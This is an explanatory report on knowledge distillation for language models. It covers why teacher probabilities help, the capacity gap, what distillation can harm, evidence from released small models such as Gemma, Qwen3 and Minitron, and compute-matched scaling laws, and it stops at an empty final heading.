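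Researchers tested whether a teacher model's probabilities carry information that labels lack by removing every 3 from the handwritten digits used to train a student model. The student still learned from the teacher's probabilities for the other digits, some of which look a little like a 3. After the researchers corrected the student's tendency to underrate the missing digit, the student recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. This is strong evidence that the probabilities do carry extra information, at least when a task has only ten possible answers.

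Another explanation is that the teacher's targets are less noisy. Each word in a text is one random sample from the words that could have appeared there, while the teacher estimates the whole distribution. Goyal's team calculated the benefit for a bigram model, where the next token depends only on the current one. If p tokens can follow, learning their probabilities to within an error of ε takes on the order of p/ε² times as many examples from text as from a perfect teacher. With ten possible continuations and an error of 0.1, the factor is roughly 1,000. With only one possible continuation, the teacher has no advantage because a single example from text is enough.

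Distillation may also act as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out that label smoothing, a common technique that moves a little probability from the right answer to all the others, is equivalent to distilling from a teacher that assigns every answer equal probability. If label smoothing helps, some of the benefit of distillation may come from softer targets, regardless of what the teacher has learned.

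A simpler explanation, that the student benefits indirectly from a teacher trained on more text, cannot fully account for the gains from distillation. Goyal and colleagues trained a teacher with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, then trained students with 1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens, with and without the teacher. The distilled student still generally did better on standard tests.

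Lu and Liu used a teacher and a student of the same size, 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each on 50 billion tokens. The student's perplexity, which is the exponential of its loss, fell by 1.0 percent on text like its training data and by 3.5 percent on other kinds of text. Regularization may explain these gains, but so may extra text, because the two models drew different samples from the same pool and the teacher had probably processed passages that the student had not. Doubling the training text of a model this size lowers its perplexity by about 7 percent, so a small part of that effect would account for the 1.0 percent gain.

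Softer targets alone are not enough to improve the student, because Lu and Liu's weakest teachers made it worse. Overfitting is also a smaller danger in language pretraining, where a model typically processes most of its text only once or a few times. The noise explanation fits language models best. Unlike the others, it implies that distillation should help most where many continuations are plausible, and little or not at all where only one is right.

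### When a better teacher makes a worse student

One might expect the best available teacher to produce the best student. Often it does not, and researchers call this the capacity gap.

The most careful evidence comes from Busbridge and colleagues, who trained a series of teachers at about 20 tokens per parameter and distilled them into students of five sizes, with several amounts of text for each. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, so no other training signal could affect the result. As the teachers improved, the students' loss on real text first fell and then, in some cases, rose again. The mismatch between the student's probabilities and the teacher's grew steadily. A teacher's size and training text affected the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. The relevant gap between teacher and student is therefore in ability, and a teacher can become too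 good for a student by training longer as well as by being larger.

They also proved that the effect occurs in a much simpler setting, where a model is a weighted sum of fixed patterns and the sum of its squared weights is limited. Suppose the limit is 2.25 and the target is a sum of nine patterns, each with a weight of 1. A teacher that can use only two patterns gives both a weight of 1. A teacher that can use all nine must stay within the same limit, so it gives each a weight of 0.5. The larger teacher is much closer to the target, with a total squared error of 2.25 instead of 7.

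A student that can use only the first two patterns copies the weights its teacher gave them. Its error is 7 with the small teacher, which is the lowest it can reach. With the large teacher its error rises to 7.5, because that teacher is less accurate on the patterns the student can represent in exchange for fitting others that the student can't.

Small neural networks showed the same pattern on an artificial puzzle with easy and hard cases. A student with 256 units per layer improved as the teacher grew, then got worse. Giving a large teacher more training data had a similar effect.

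In larger models the decline can be mild. Lu and Liu distilled 24 teachers into a student with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, and chose the best mixing weight for each teacher. This table shows the percentage improvement in the student's perplexity over training without a teacher, averaged over 11 collections of text unlike the student's training data.

| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 8 billion |
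|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −3.2 | −1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 30 billion | −0.5 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| 50 billion | 1.6 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| 80 billion | 2.6 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| 100 billion | 3.1 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| 300 billion | 4.4 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

The largest teacher helped most after 100 billion tokens and less after 300 billion, when a teacher no larger than the student did as well as one nearly five times its size. Every teacher in the bottom row was still much better than no teacher.

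The drop from 8.9 to 7.2 is probably real, because repeat runs with a different random seed differed by less than 1 percent on this measure. The differences along the bottom row are too small to rank the teachers. Lu and Liu also report that the gain from the largest teacher on 15 benchmarks fell from 4.3 to 2.8 percent. That evidence is weaker, because two 3.8-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seed were 1.7 percent apart.

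On text like the training data, the gain from the largest teacher hardly fell, from a peak of 4.3 percent to 4.0 percent. Busbridge and colleagues' student models learned only from the teacher, while Lu and Liu's also learned from the true next tokens. Mixing in the real text may therefore limit the damage from a teacher that is too strong. Busbridge and colleagues mention two other remedies from earlier work: stopping the teacher's training early and distilling through a model of intermediate size.

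Some improvements to a teacher do help the student. Goyal's team compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as teachers: the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, and one trained by reinforcement learning to reason. The reasoning version produced the best student, even on general language tests that involve little reasoning. Most developers have used base models as teachers for pretraining, and this result suggests they may have missed an easy way to improve their students.

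### What distillation can harm

If the teacher helps most where many continuations are plausible, distillation should help least with copying, where only one is correct. Language models often need to copy, as when they answer a question about where someone works by finding the name earlier in a document and repeating it exactly. Much of this ability comes from induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Copying is central to in-context learning, the use of information from the prompt rather than from training.

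When a token is copied from earlier in the text, the text already provides a perfect target. A real teacher provides a slightly worse one, because it puts some probability on wrong tokens. Goyal and colleagues tested whether this harms students of 1 billion parameters. Distilled students trained on less text than the teacher did better on tests of in-context learning than students trained without distillation, but the advantage shrank as the amount of text grew. When student and teacher were trained on the same trillion tokens, the distilled student was worse at finding a fact in a long document and at answering from a passage that contradicted common knowledge. It was still better at ordinary reading comprehension, so the harm is limited to some uses of the prompt.

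They also tried dropping the teacher's probabilities and using only the true token at the 15 percent of positions where the teacher was most certain. This recovered part of the lost performance on both affected tests without lowering scores on standard benchmarks. Raising the share to 30 percent brought no further improvement and lowered the standard benchmark scores.

The same property of distillation helps a model gain more from repeated attempts. Goyal's team trained 1-billion-parameter models on 125 billion tokens, with Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the distilled model did slightly worse than an ordinary one when each had a single attempt. With 16 attempts, the distilled model solved about 28 percent of the problems and the ordinary model 23 percent. With more weight on the teacher during training, a distilled model beat an ordinary one that was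 trained on twice as much text when both had 16 attempts. This held on GSM8K and on two other tests of math and programming.

This is possible because the best strategy for one attempt is different from the best strategy for many. Suppose answer A is right 55 percent of the time and answer B is right otherwise. A model that always answers A scores 55 percent however often it tries, while a model that picks between them at random scores 50 percent on one attempt but has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in four. Distilled students learn more accurately how probability is spread over the plausible answers, so repeated sampling covers more of them. As with overtraining, the gain is useful only when there is a way to tell which attempt is right.

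This conclusion about diversity may not extend to students trained on teacher-written text. Goyal and colleagues note that other researchers reached different conclusions for that method, and they suspect that it is hard to get a teacher to write sufficiently varied text.

Students can also pick up a teacher's faults. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student will inherit its teacher's biases even if its own training text has none, and they cite work showing that students can amplify small errors and exaggerate the teacher's confidence. A student's average score can also hide a large loss on one task. DistilBERT averaged 2.5 points below BERT across nine tasks, but it scored 59.9 to BERT's 69.3 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task with few training examples.

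## How large are the gains in released small models?

A developer can measure what a teacher model adds only by training the same model with and without one and changing nothing else. Few developers have published such a test. Most of the evidence comes from comparing a new release with an older one, and the two also differ in data, design and later tuning.

### Tests that change only the method

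*Gemma 2* (2024) reports one of the clearest tests of distillation, which Google ran for its open-weight Gemma models. Google trained two versions of a 2-billion-parameter model, each on 500 billion tokens. One learned from the actual next tokens, and the other from the probabilities that a 7-billion-parameter teacher assigned to possible next tokens. Averaged over three unnamed benchmarks, the model scored 60.3 without the teacher and 67.7 with it, which is roughly a fifth fewer errors.

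Google also used the same teacher to train smaller students. Distillation lowered perplexity from 23 to 21 at 200 million parameters, from 19 to 17 at 400 million, and from 17 to 15 at 1 billion. The distilled 400-million-parameter model matched the ordinary 1-billion-parameter one, so distillation helped about as much as making the student 2.5 times larger. That multiple is rough because Google rounded the perplexities to whole numbers.

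The main test matched the number of tokens but not the compute. Running the teacher over 500 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, slightly more than training the student. Google also did not publish how much text the teacher had trained on, and some of the gain may come from text that the student never processed. The test used only a quarter as many tokens as Google used to train the released 2B model.

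For the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team tested distillation at a later stage, as a way to teach a model to reason. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. The team started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on answers from larger models. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation, both on math and programming problems.

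On AIME 2025, a set of 30 contest problems for American high school students, the starting model scored 42.8. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 55.5 and took 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Distillation from the same starting model raised it to 65.5 and took 1,800 GPU hours. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, reinforcement learning raised the score from 42.0 to 52.9, and distillation raised it from 42.0 to 60.3. Distillation gained at least 1.6 times as much on both tests and used about a tenth of the GPU hours.

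The 1,800 hours do not include training the teacher, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The result therefore applies to a developer who already has a strong reasoning model and wants a smaller one.

The Qwen team also argues that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve. With 64 attempts at each problem, the distilled model solved 26 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025 (86.7 percent), while the starting model and the one with reinforcement learning each solved 25 (83.3 percent). The difference on AIME 2024 was also one problem, which is too small to show whether distillation has this effect.

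In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) pruned Nvidia's Nemotron-4 15B to about 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, then retrained each smaller model on 94 billion tokens with the original as its teacher. The resulting Minitron 8B scored 63.8 on MMLU, compared with 66.6 for the original and 54.7 for Nemotron-3 8B, which Nvidia had trained on 3.8 trillion tokens.

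Nvidia bases its statement that the method needs up to 40 times fewer training tokens on this comparison. But Nemotron-3 belongs to an earlier generation, and Minitron inherited weights from a model that had trained on 8 trillion tokens. A test with 4-billion-parameter models better separates the effects of pruning and the teacher. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, a model trained from scratch on 150 billion tokens scored 46.2. A pruned model retrained on 150 billion tokens without a teacher scored 50.9, and one retrained on 100 billion tokens with a teacher scored 51.0. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25, the same three models scored 24.4, 24.6 and 37.8. Pruning accounts for nearly all of the gain on HellaSwag, and the teacher accounts for nearly all of the gain on MMLU.

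The researchers chose these token counts to equalize compute. But by the usual rules of thumb, the distilled run took about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP and the other two about 3.8 × 10²¹. The conclusion still holds because a model trained from scratch on 400 billion tokens, using about 10²² FLOP, scored only 48.2 on HellaSwag and 26.2 on MMLU.

Muralidharan and colleagues calculate that pruning and distillation cut the compute needed to train the whole family of three models by a factor of 1.8. Nvidia has to train the 15-billion-parameter model either way, and it accounts for more than half of the family's compute, so the savings would be only slightly larger even if the smaller models took no compute to train. The calculation leaves out the compute used to run the teacher, but including it lowers the factor only to about 1.77.

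Nvidia later applied the method to another company's model, making 4-billion-parameter models from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, 2024). According to *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, Nvidia first trained the teacher further on 100 billion tokens of the new data, a step called "teacher correction", and then used about 94 billion tokens for distillation. By the 6ND rule, correcting the teacher takes about twice as much compute as training the student.

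### What developers disclose

The table gives training compute for the student alone, estimated with the 6ND rule. Parameter counts for Gemma 2 and 3 include embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, but exclude the parts that process images.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Teacher | Student's training FLOP | Evidence of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | 770 | Larger model, unnamed | 3.1 × 10²² | 67.7 against 60.3 in a test on 500 billion tokens |
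| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 billion | 8 trillion | 870 | Apparently Gemma 2 27B | 4.4 × 10²³ | No test at this size |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 | Unnamed | 1.2 × 10²² | Test of teacher size only |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.9 billion | 4 trillion | 1,000 | Unnamed | 9.3 × 10²² | As above |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.8 billion | 12 trillion | 1,000 | Unnamed | 8.5 × 10²³ | As above |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.0 billion | 14 trillion | 520 | Unnamed | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | As above |
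| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 billion effective, 5.1 billion in all | Undisclosed | Unknown | Undisclosed | Unknown | No test |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7 billion | Undisclosed | Unknown | Undisclosed | Unknown | No test |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | Larger Qwen3 models, after pretraining | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | AIME 2025: 65.5, against 55.5 with reinforcement learning |
| Minitron 8B | 8.3 billion | 94 billion | 11 | Nemotron-4 15B | 4.7 × 10²¹ | MMLU: 63.8, against 54.7 for an older model |
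| Minitron 4B | 4.2 billion | 94 billion | 22 | Nemotron-4 15B | 2.4 × 10²¹ | MMLU: 37.8 against 24.6 in a test of pruned models |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | Up to 9 trillion | 9,000 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 5.4 × 10²² | No test |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | Up to 9 trillion | 3,000 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 1.6 × 10²³ | No test |

Apart from Minitron, every model here with a known token count is heavily overtrained as well as distilled. *Gemma 2* reports that small models were taking up to 15 trillion tokens to improve by 1 or 2 percent. Google deliberately combined overtraining with distillation so that its models would learn more from each token, as a substitute for text it did not have. The paper reports training on more than 50 times the compute-optimal number of tokens, though the figure is closer to 40 if the optimum is 20 tokens per parameter.

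Google has disclosed less with each generation of Gemma. For Gemma 2, it published a comparison of training with and without a teacher model. It trained the 27-billion-parameter model without a teacher, and its mention of a "target distillation from 27B to 9B" implies that this model was the teacher for the 9B version.

For Gemma 3, Google used a teacher at every size, including 27B, and trained on 256 sampled probabilities per token. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) does not identify the teacher and reports no run without one. In an experiment comparing two teachers, the smaller one produced the better student in short training runs, and the larger one did in long runs. Google's researchers suspect that earlier work favored small teachers because the regularizing effect of a weaker teacher outweighed the benefit of a better one in those experiments.

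Google first released Gemma 4 in April 2026. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), published in July, describes pretraining as similar to Gemma 3's, which suggests distillation, but it does not name a teacher, give a token count or report any test of distillation. It lists the number of chips used for each model, such as 10,240 for the 31B version, but not how long they ran, so outsiders cannot calculate the training compute from it.

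Meta names the teacher models it used but doesn't report how much they improved the smaller models. For Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, it pruned larger models and used the probabilities predicted by Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as training targets, according to the model card that NVIDIA reproduces. Epoch AI reports that Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth. One of them, Maverick, was "codistilled", meaning that Meta trained it while Behemoth was still in training.

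The Llama 4 models had a very large teacher but did not come out clearly ahead of their rivals. In tests of base models by the Qwen team, a competitor, Llama 4 Scout scored 78.3 on MMLU, against 78.7 for Gemma 3 27B and 83.3 for Qwen2.5-32B. Maverick scored 85.2, against 86.1 for Qwen2.5-72B. Scout and Maverick activate only 17 billion parameters per token, so they take less compute to run than these rivals, but they have 109 billion and 402 billion parameters in total.

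Google has decided against distillation at least once. In *T5Gemma 2* (2025), its researchers adapted Gemma 3 models to a different design and trained them without a teacher, because loading the teacher's data added too much overhead. They had concluded from earlier experiments that the benefit of distillation depends heavily on the capacities of the teacher and the student.

### Why each generation beats the last

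Google treats the improvement from the first Gemma 2B to Gemma 2 2B as confirmation that distillation works. The average score on 17 benchmarks rose from 44.2 to 48.7, although the newer model trained on 2 trillion tokens instead of 3 trillion. But Google also changed the network's design. In its test on a 9-billion-parameter model, making the network deeper instead of wider raised the average on four benchmarks from 50.8 to 52.0. Some of the improvement between generations would therefore probably have happened without distillation.

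Gemma 3 combined even more changes. Google describes the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B as competitive with Gemma 2 27B, a model seven times its size. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the small model scored 75.6 and the large one 55.6. The small model scored lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (43.6 against 56.9), and on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts (4.0 against 9.2). Google credits the gains in math to its new tuning recipe, which combined distillation from a large tuned model with reinforcement learning, but it does not report how much each contributed.

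Better and more plentiful text can produce a similar jump. The Qwen team describes no use of a teacher's probabilities in Qwen3's pretraining, yet the 8-billion-parameter base model beat Qwen2.5-14B on more than half of 15 benchmarks. Training the smaller model took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the larger model's 1.5 × 10²⁴, because the team had doubled the training text. The refitted loss formula predicts a loss about 0.02 higher for the smaller model, so something besides the extra text must have helped.

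Synthetic text is one possible source of the gains. Earlier Qwen models generated trillions of the tokens in Qwen3's training set, including textbooks, questions with answers, and code. Training on another model's text is also distillation, so Qwen3 cannot serve as a baseline trained without a teacher.

Differences in training data and compute can outweigh the effect of a teacher. Gemma 3 1B had a teacher throughout pretraining, but its base model scored 26.3 on MMLU in the Qwen team's tests, barely above guessing. Qwen3-0.6B scored 52.8 after training on 60,000 tokens per parameter, with about ten times as much compute as the Gemma model.

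The largest jump in the Gemma family came with Gemma 4. In *Gemma 4* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis compares the generations on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The top score rose from 10 for Gemma 3 27B to 39 for Gemma 4 31B. Among the smaller models, scores rose from 6 for Gemma 3n E4B to 19 for Gemma 4 E4B, and from 5 for Gemma 3n E2B to 15 for Gemma 4 E2B.

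Size explains little of this gain, since the largest model grew by only about 15 percent. But Gemma 4's index scores come from its thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Gemma 3 has no such mode.

Qwen3 gives an idea of how much thinking matters, because the same weights can be run with or without it. For Qwen3-32B, thinking raised the score on AIME 2025 from 20.2 to 72.9, on LiveCodeBench from 31.3 to 65.7, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 54.6 to 68.4. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, scores rose from 20.8 to 89.2 on AIME 2026, from 29.1 to 80.0 on a newer version of LiveCodeBench, and from 42.4 to 84.3 on GPQA Diamond. If thinking added as many points for Gemma 4 as for Qwen3, it would account for about three-quarters of the gain in math, two-thirds in programming and one-third in science.

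This is a rough comparison between different model families. Thinking makes answers longer, but a model also has to learn to reason usefully, which developers may teach by reinforcement learning, distillation or both. Google has not published enough about Gemma 4's tuning to separate the effects of the two.

Benchmark contamination, where test questions or their answers appear in the training text, is another possible cause of the gains. Google filters out known test questions, but the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* warns that some risk of contamination always remains, which makes firm conclusions harder. Contamination cannot explain every gain, because Gemma 4's pretraining data end in January 2025 and so do not contain the problems from AIME 2026. That cutoff does not rule out contamination on older tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond.

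Google reports that Gemma 4 E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. According to Google DeepMind's model card, the count of 2.3 billion leaves out large embedding tables that the model uses only for quick lookups. With them, the total is 5.1 billion, about a fifth of the larger model's. E2B needs roughly one-twelfth as much compute per token, but it uses more compute per answer if thinking makes its answers more than about twelve times as long as the larger model's.

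The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* includes one set of tests with thinking turned off, all on long texts. E2B scored below Gemma 3 27B on four of the six tests with results for both models. On GraphWalks, which requires following connections through a long description of a network, E2B scored 4.1 and Gemma 3 27B scored 32.8. Gemma 4 31B scored higher than Gemma 3 27B on all six, so its improvement does not come only from thinking. But Google also redesigned how the models handle long texts, so these results do not isolate the effect of a teacher either.

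Human ratings show a smaller difference than the benchmarks do. On Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers, Gemma 4 31B had a rating of 1451 in June 2026 and Gemma 3 27B had 1366. That gap means users would prefer the newer model's answer about 62 percent of the time.

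## Does distillation still pay once the teacher's compute is counted?

In most tests of distillation, two students are trained on the same amount of text, one with a teacher and one without, and their scores are compared. This favors distillation because it leaves out the teacher's compute. Busbridge and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, instead compared distillation with supervised pretraining (ordinary pretraining on the actual next token) at the same total compute. They found that distillation produces the better student up to a certain compute budget if a suitable teacher already exists, but that supervised pretraining is better if a developer would have to train the teacher for a single student.

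### The experiments

A student's loss could depend on the size and training text of both the student and the teacher. To separate these effects, the team trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, in three sets of runs.

For the first set of runs, they trained six teachers, from 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They distilled each teacher into students of many sizes at four fixed compute budgets. A larger student trains on less text at the same budget, so these runs show how the student's size and amount of training text affect the result when the teacher stays the same.

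The second set held the student fixed and varied the teacher. At each of four compute budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP, some teachers were large and trained briefly, while others were small and trained for longer. For each student, plotting its loss against the teacher's loss gave a single smooth curve, regardless of the teacher's size or how much text it was trained on. The third set paired ten teachers with students of five sizes and showed the capacity gap, in which improving the teacher past some point makes the student worse.

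It makes sense that a teacher's size has no separate effect. These students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, so size could matter only by changing those probabilities, and the teacher's loss measures how well they fit real text. The loss was a sufficient guide in these runs, though this wasn't guaranteed, because two teachers with the same average loss could make different mistakes.

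### A law for the student's loss

The team summarized the results in a formula:

L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher on real text, and N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and training tokens. The bracket has the same form as the penalties in the Chinchilla formula, with its own constants. The student's loss is thus the teacher's loss plus an amount for imperfect copying. The factor g describes how hard this teacher is for this student to copy:

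g = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d₁L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L₀ is the loss the same student would reach on the same amount of text without a teacher, as predicted from 73 supervised runs. The other constants come from 697 distillation runs. The team chose this form to meet three conditions: a student with unlimited size and text should match its teacher, a student whose teacher guesses at random should also guess at random, and a teacher should eventually become too good for its student.

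A student with 546 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter without a teacher, has a predicted loss of 2.51. A teacher with 1.82 billion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, has a predicted loss of 2.25. The law adds 0.17 for imperfect copying, so the distilled student's predicted loss is 2.42, which matches the reported loss for a student and teacher of these sizes.

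A better teacher, with a loss of 2.00, lowers the first term by 0.25 but raises the second by 0.20, so the student's loss falls by only 0.05. If the law holds for stronger teachers, this student does best when the teacher's loss is about 1.8 and gets worse if the teacher's loss is any lower.

The law matches the runs to within about 1 percent, including those with students stronger than the ones used to fit it. But it always puts the student's loss above the teacher's, so it cannot reproduce some runs in which a student larger than its teacher reached a lower loss.

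### Four ways to count

The compute for a distilled student has three parts:

total = 6N_S D_S + a × 2N_T D_S + b × 6N_T D_T

The first is training the student, the second is running the teacher over the student's text, and the third is training the teacher on its own D_T tokens. The switches a and b are each 1 if the developer has to supply the compute for that part and 0 if not. The team's calculations also include attention, which matters for small models that handle long texts. The switches give four scenarios.

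| Compute counted | Typical situation | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Student training only | The teacher exists and the developer has saved its outputs | Distillation, up to a threshold |
| Student training and running the teacher | The teacher exists but the developer still has to run it | Distillation, up to a threshold |
| Student training and teacher training | The developer trains a teacher and saves its outputs for many students | Supervised pretraining |
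| All three | The developer trains a teacher for one student | Supervised pretraining |

When the count includes training the teacher, distillation only draws level with supervised pretraining, and only at very large budgets.

The totals can differ greatly. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters learns from 20 billion tokens, with a teacher whose loss is 2.00. The law predicts a student loss of 2.28. Without a teacher, the same model would need about 58 billion tokens to reach that loss, which takes 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The team's supervised formula predicts that a teacher could reach a loss of 2.00 with 7.75 billion parameters and 155 billion tokens, or with 3 billion parameters and about 920 billion tokens. This table gives the total compute for each, in FLOP.

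| Compute counted | 7.75-billion-parameter teacher | 3-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Student training only | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Student training and running the teacher | 4.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Student training and teacher training | 7.3 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²² |
| All three | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²² |

If the teacher's compute is not counted, distillation takes about a third as much compute as supervised pretraining. When the compute for running the teacher is included, distillation from the smaller of the two teachers still takes less compute than supervised pretraining, but distillation from the larger one takes more. Training either teacher takes at least 20 times as much compute as the whole supervised run.

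Using a teacher that takes less compute to train narrows the gap, but distillation still takes more compute than supervised pretraining. Training a teacher with 1.82 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens takes 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Distilling from it would bring the student's loss to about 2.34, which supervised pretraining reaches with a total of 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Where supervised pretraining catches up

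Even a free teacher eventually stops helping. This table shows the predicted loss of a 1-billion-parameter student trained on different amounts of text.

| Student's training tokens | No teacher | Teacher with a loss of 2.25 | Teacher with a loss of 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.375 | 2.335 | 2.277 |
| 100 billion | 2.240 | 2.279 | 2.204 |
| 1 trillion | 2.142 | 2.258 | 2.137 |
| 16 trillion | 2.099 | 2.254 | 2.105 |

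Without a teacher, the student approaches the lowest loss its size allows, about 2.08. With the weaker teacher, its loss levels off near the teacher's 2.25, because more text only makes it match the teacher more closely. The stronger teacher helps for longer, but the student never copies it perfectly and ends up with a slightly higher loss than it would reach without a teacher. Distillation reaches the same limit as supervised pretraining only if the teacher is exactly right for the student.

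The threshold rises with the student's size, because a larger model needs more text to approach its limit, so a teacher can speed up its learning for longer. If the developer can choose the ideal teacher and its compute isn't counted, the published constants imply a threshold of roughly 3 trillion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter student and 30 trillion for a 10-billion-parameter one, or about 3,000 tokens per parameter. These figures could be several times too high or too low, because the predicted losses with and without distillation are very close near the threshold and no run in the study used more than 512 billion tokens.

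Developers train small models in this range, including Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B. If the law held for them, learning only from a teacher would have barely changed their final loss, or slightly raised it.

The threshold applies to students that learn only from a teacher. Busbridge and colleagues suggest that a developer could distill first and switch to training on the actual next tokens once the teacher stops helping, but they leave this for future work. Giving the actual tokens some weight throughout training should also keep a student from getting stuck at a weak teacher's level.

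The threshold also conflicts with earlier research on image recognition, which found that distillation works best over very long training. The team is unsure why, but notes that the image models trained on the same pictures many times, while its own language models trained on little repeated text.

### Why a teacher for one student doesn't pay

Supervised pretraining directly reduces the loss on real text, which is what the comparison measures. Distillation reduces the mismatch with a teacher, which first had to learn from real text using additional compute. Busbridge's team therefore finds it unsurprising that training a teacher first doesn't save compute overall. If it did, an indirect method would beat direct optimization of the same quantity.

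This is a reason to expect the result but doesn't prove it. A larger model can reach a small overtrained model's loss with less compute, so a developer might hope to save compute by training the larger model and then transferring its ability to the small one.

According to the scaling law, distillation takes more compute than it saves once the teacher's training is counted. For example, a 1-billion-parameter student might be trained on a trillion tokens, about 50 times the compute-optimal amount. With the ideal teacher, it reaches a loss that would otherwise take about 1.26 trillion tokens, which saves 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training that teacher takes about 10²² FLOP, six times the compute saved.

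The result applies to a single student. A developer who wants several students, or also plans to sell access to the teacher, can divide the teacher's compute among these uses. Distillation may then use less compute per student than training without a teacher.

### Dividing the budget

Developers who do train a teacher have to decide how much compute to give it. When their compute budget has to cover all three parts, the best split depends on the size of the budget and the size of the student.

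| Student | Total budget | Best use of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 3 billion parameters | Up to about 10²¹ FLOP | Mostly training the teacher |
| Up to about 3 billion parameters | 10²⁵ FLOP or more | Half training the student, half running the teacher, with little for training the teacher |
| 10 billion parameters or more | Up to about 10²¹ FLOP | Mostly training the student |
| 10 billion parameters or more | 10²⁵ FLOP or more | About a third for each part |

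As the compute budget grows, the student learns from more text, and the teacher has to process all of it. A larger teacher uses more compute per token, while training a teacher for longer improves it without increasing the compute needed to run it. The best teacher is therefore roughly compute-optimal at small budgets. At larger budgets, it grows until it is slightly bigger than the student, and after that the extra compute goes into training it on more text. If the developer saves the teacher's outputs for reuse, the compute needed to run the teacher no longer affects the choice of teacher, and the best one is compute-optimal at every budget.

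When a teacher already exists, the savings depend on which teachers are available. In the paper's two examples, distilling a 500-million-parameter student to a loss of 2.4 takes about three-quarters of the compute of supervised pretraining, and distilling a 10-billion-parameter student to a loss of 2.2 takes about half. The paper labels these figures as including the teacher's training, but that contradicts its main finding, and the figures fit the case where the teacher already exists.

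They are also optimistic because they assume a teacher trained on 10¹⁷ tokens, far more text than anyone has. In that scenario, training the teacher on more text adds nothing to the compute total, so the optimal amount was the largest the calculation allowed.

### How far the results reach

All the models were trained on C4, a collection of English web pages, and the longest runs repeated some of the text. Students with lower losses also did better on ordinary English benchmarks, so loss was a reasonable measure of performance on those benchmarks. On MMLU and the math problems of GSM8K, most of the models scored near chance. The study therefore provides little evidence about how distillation affects mathematical ability or expert knowledge.

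Google's test for Gemma 2 suggests that the gains can be larger than the law implies. For a 2-billion-parameter student trained on 500 billion tokens, the law predicts that even the ideal teacher lowers the loss by only about 0.014. In Google's test at that size, the distilled model made about a fifth fewer errors. Google used different data and a different measure, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they are a reason not to apply the thresholds directly to other models.

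The lowest-compute scenario also depends on developers being able to save a teacher's outputs without losing quality. To reduce storage, Busbridge and colleagues tried keeping only the 128 most likely tokens at each position. This raised the student's loss by 0.11, more than distillation had lowered it in the 546-million-parameter example. Giving the actual next token 30 percent of the weight brought the loss back to within 0.01 of the result with the teacher's full outputs.

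*The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) cites later work in which saved, shortened teacher outputs gave nearly the same training loss as running the teacher live. But it points out that both versions in that comparison used shortened outputs, so the result does not show that shortened outputs match the quality of the full probabilities.

### Later tests

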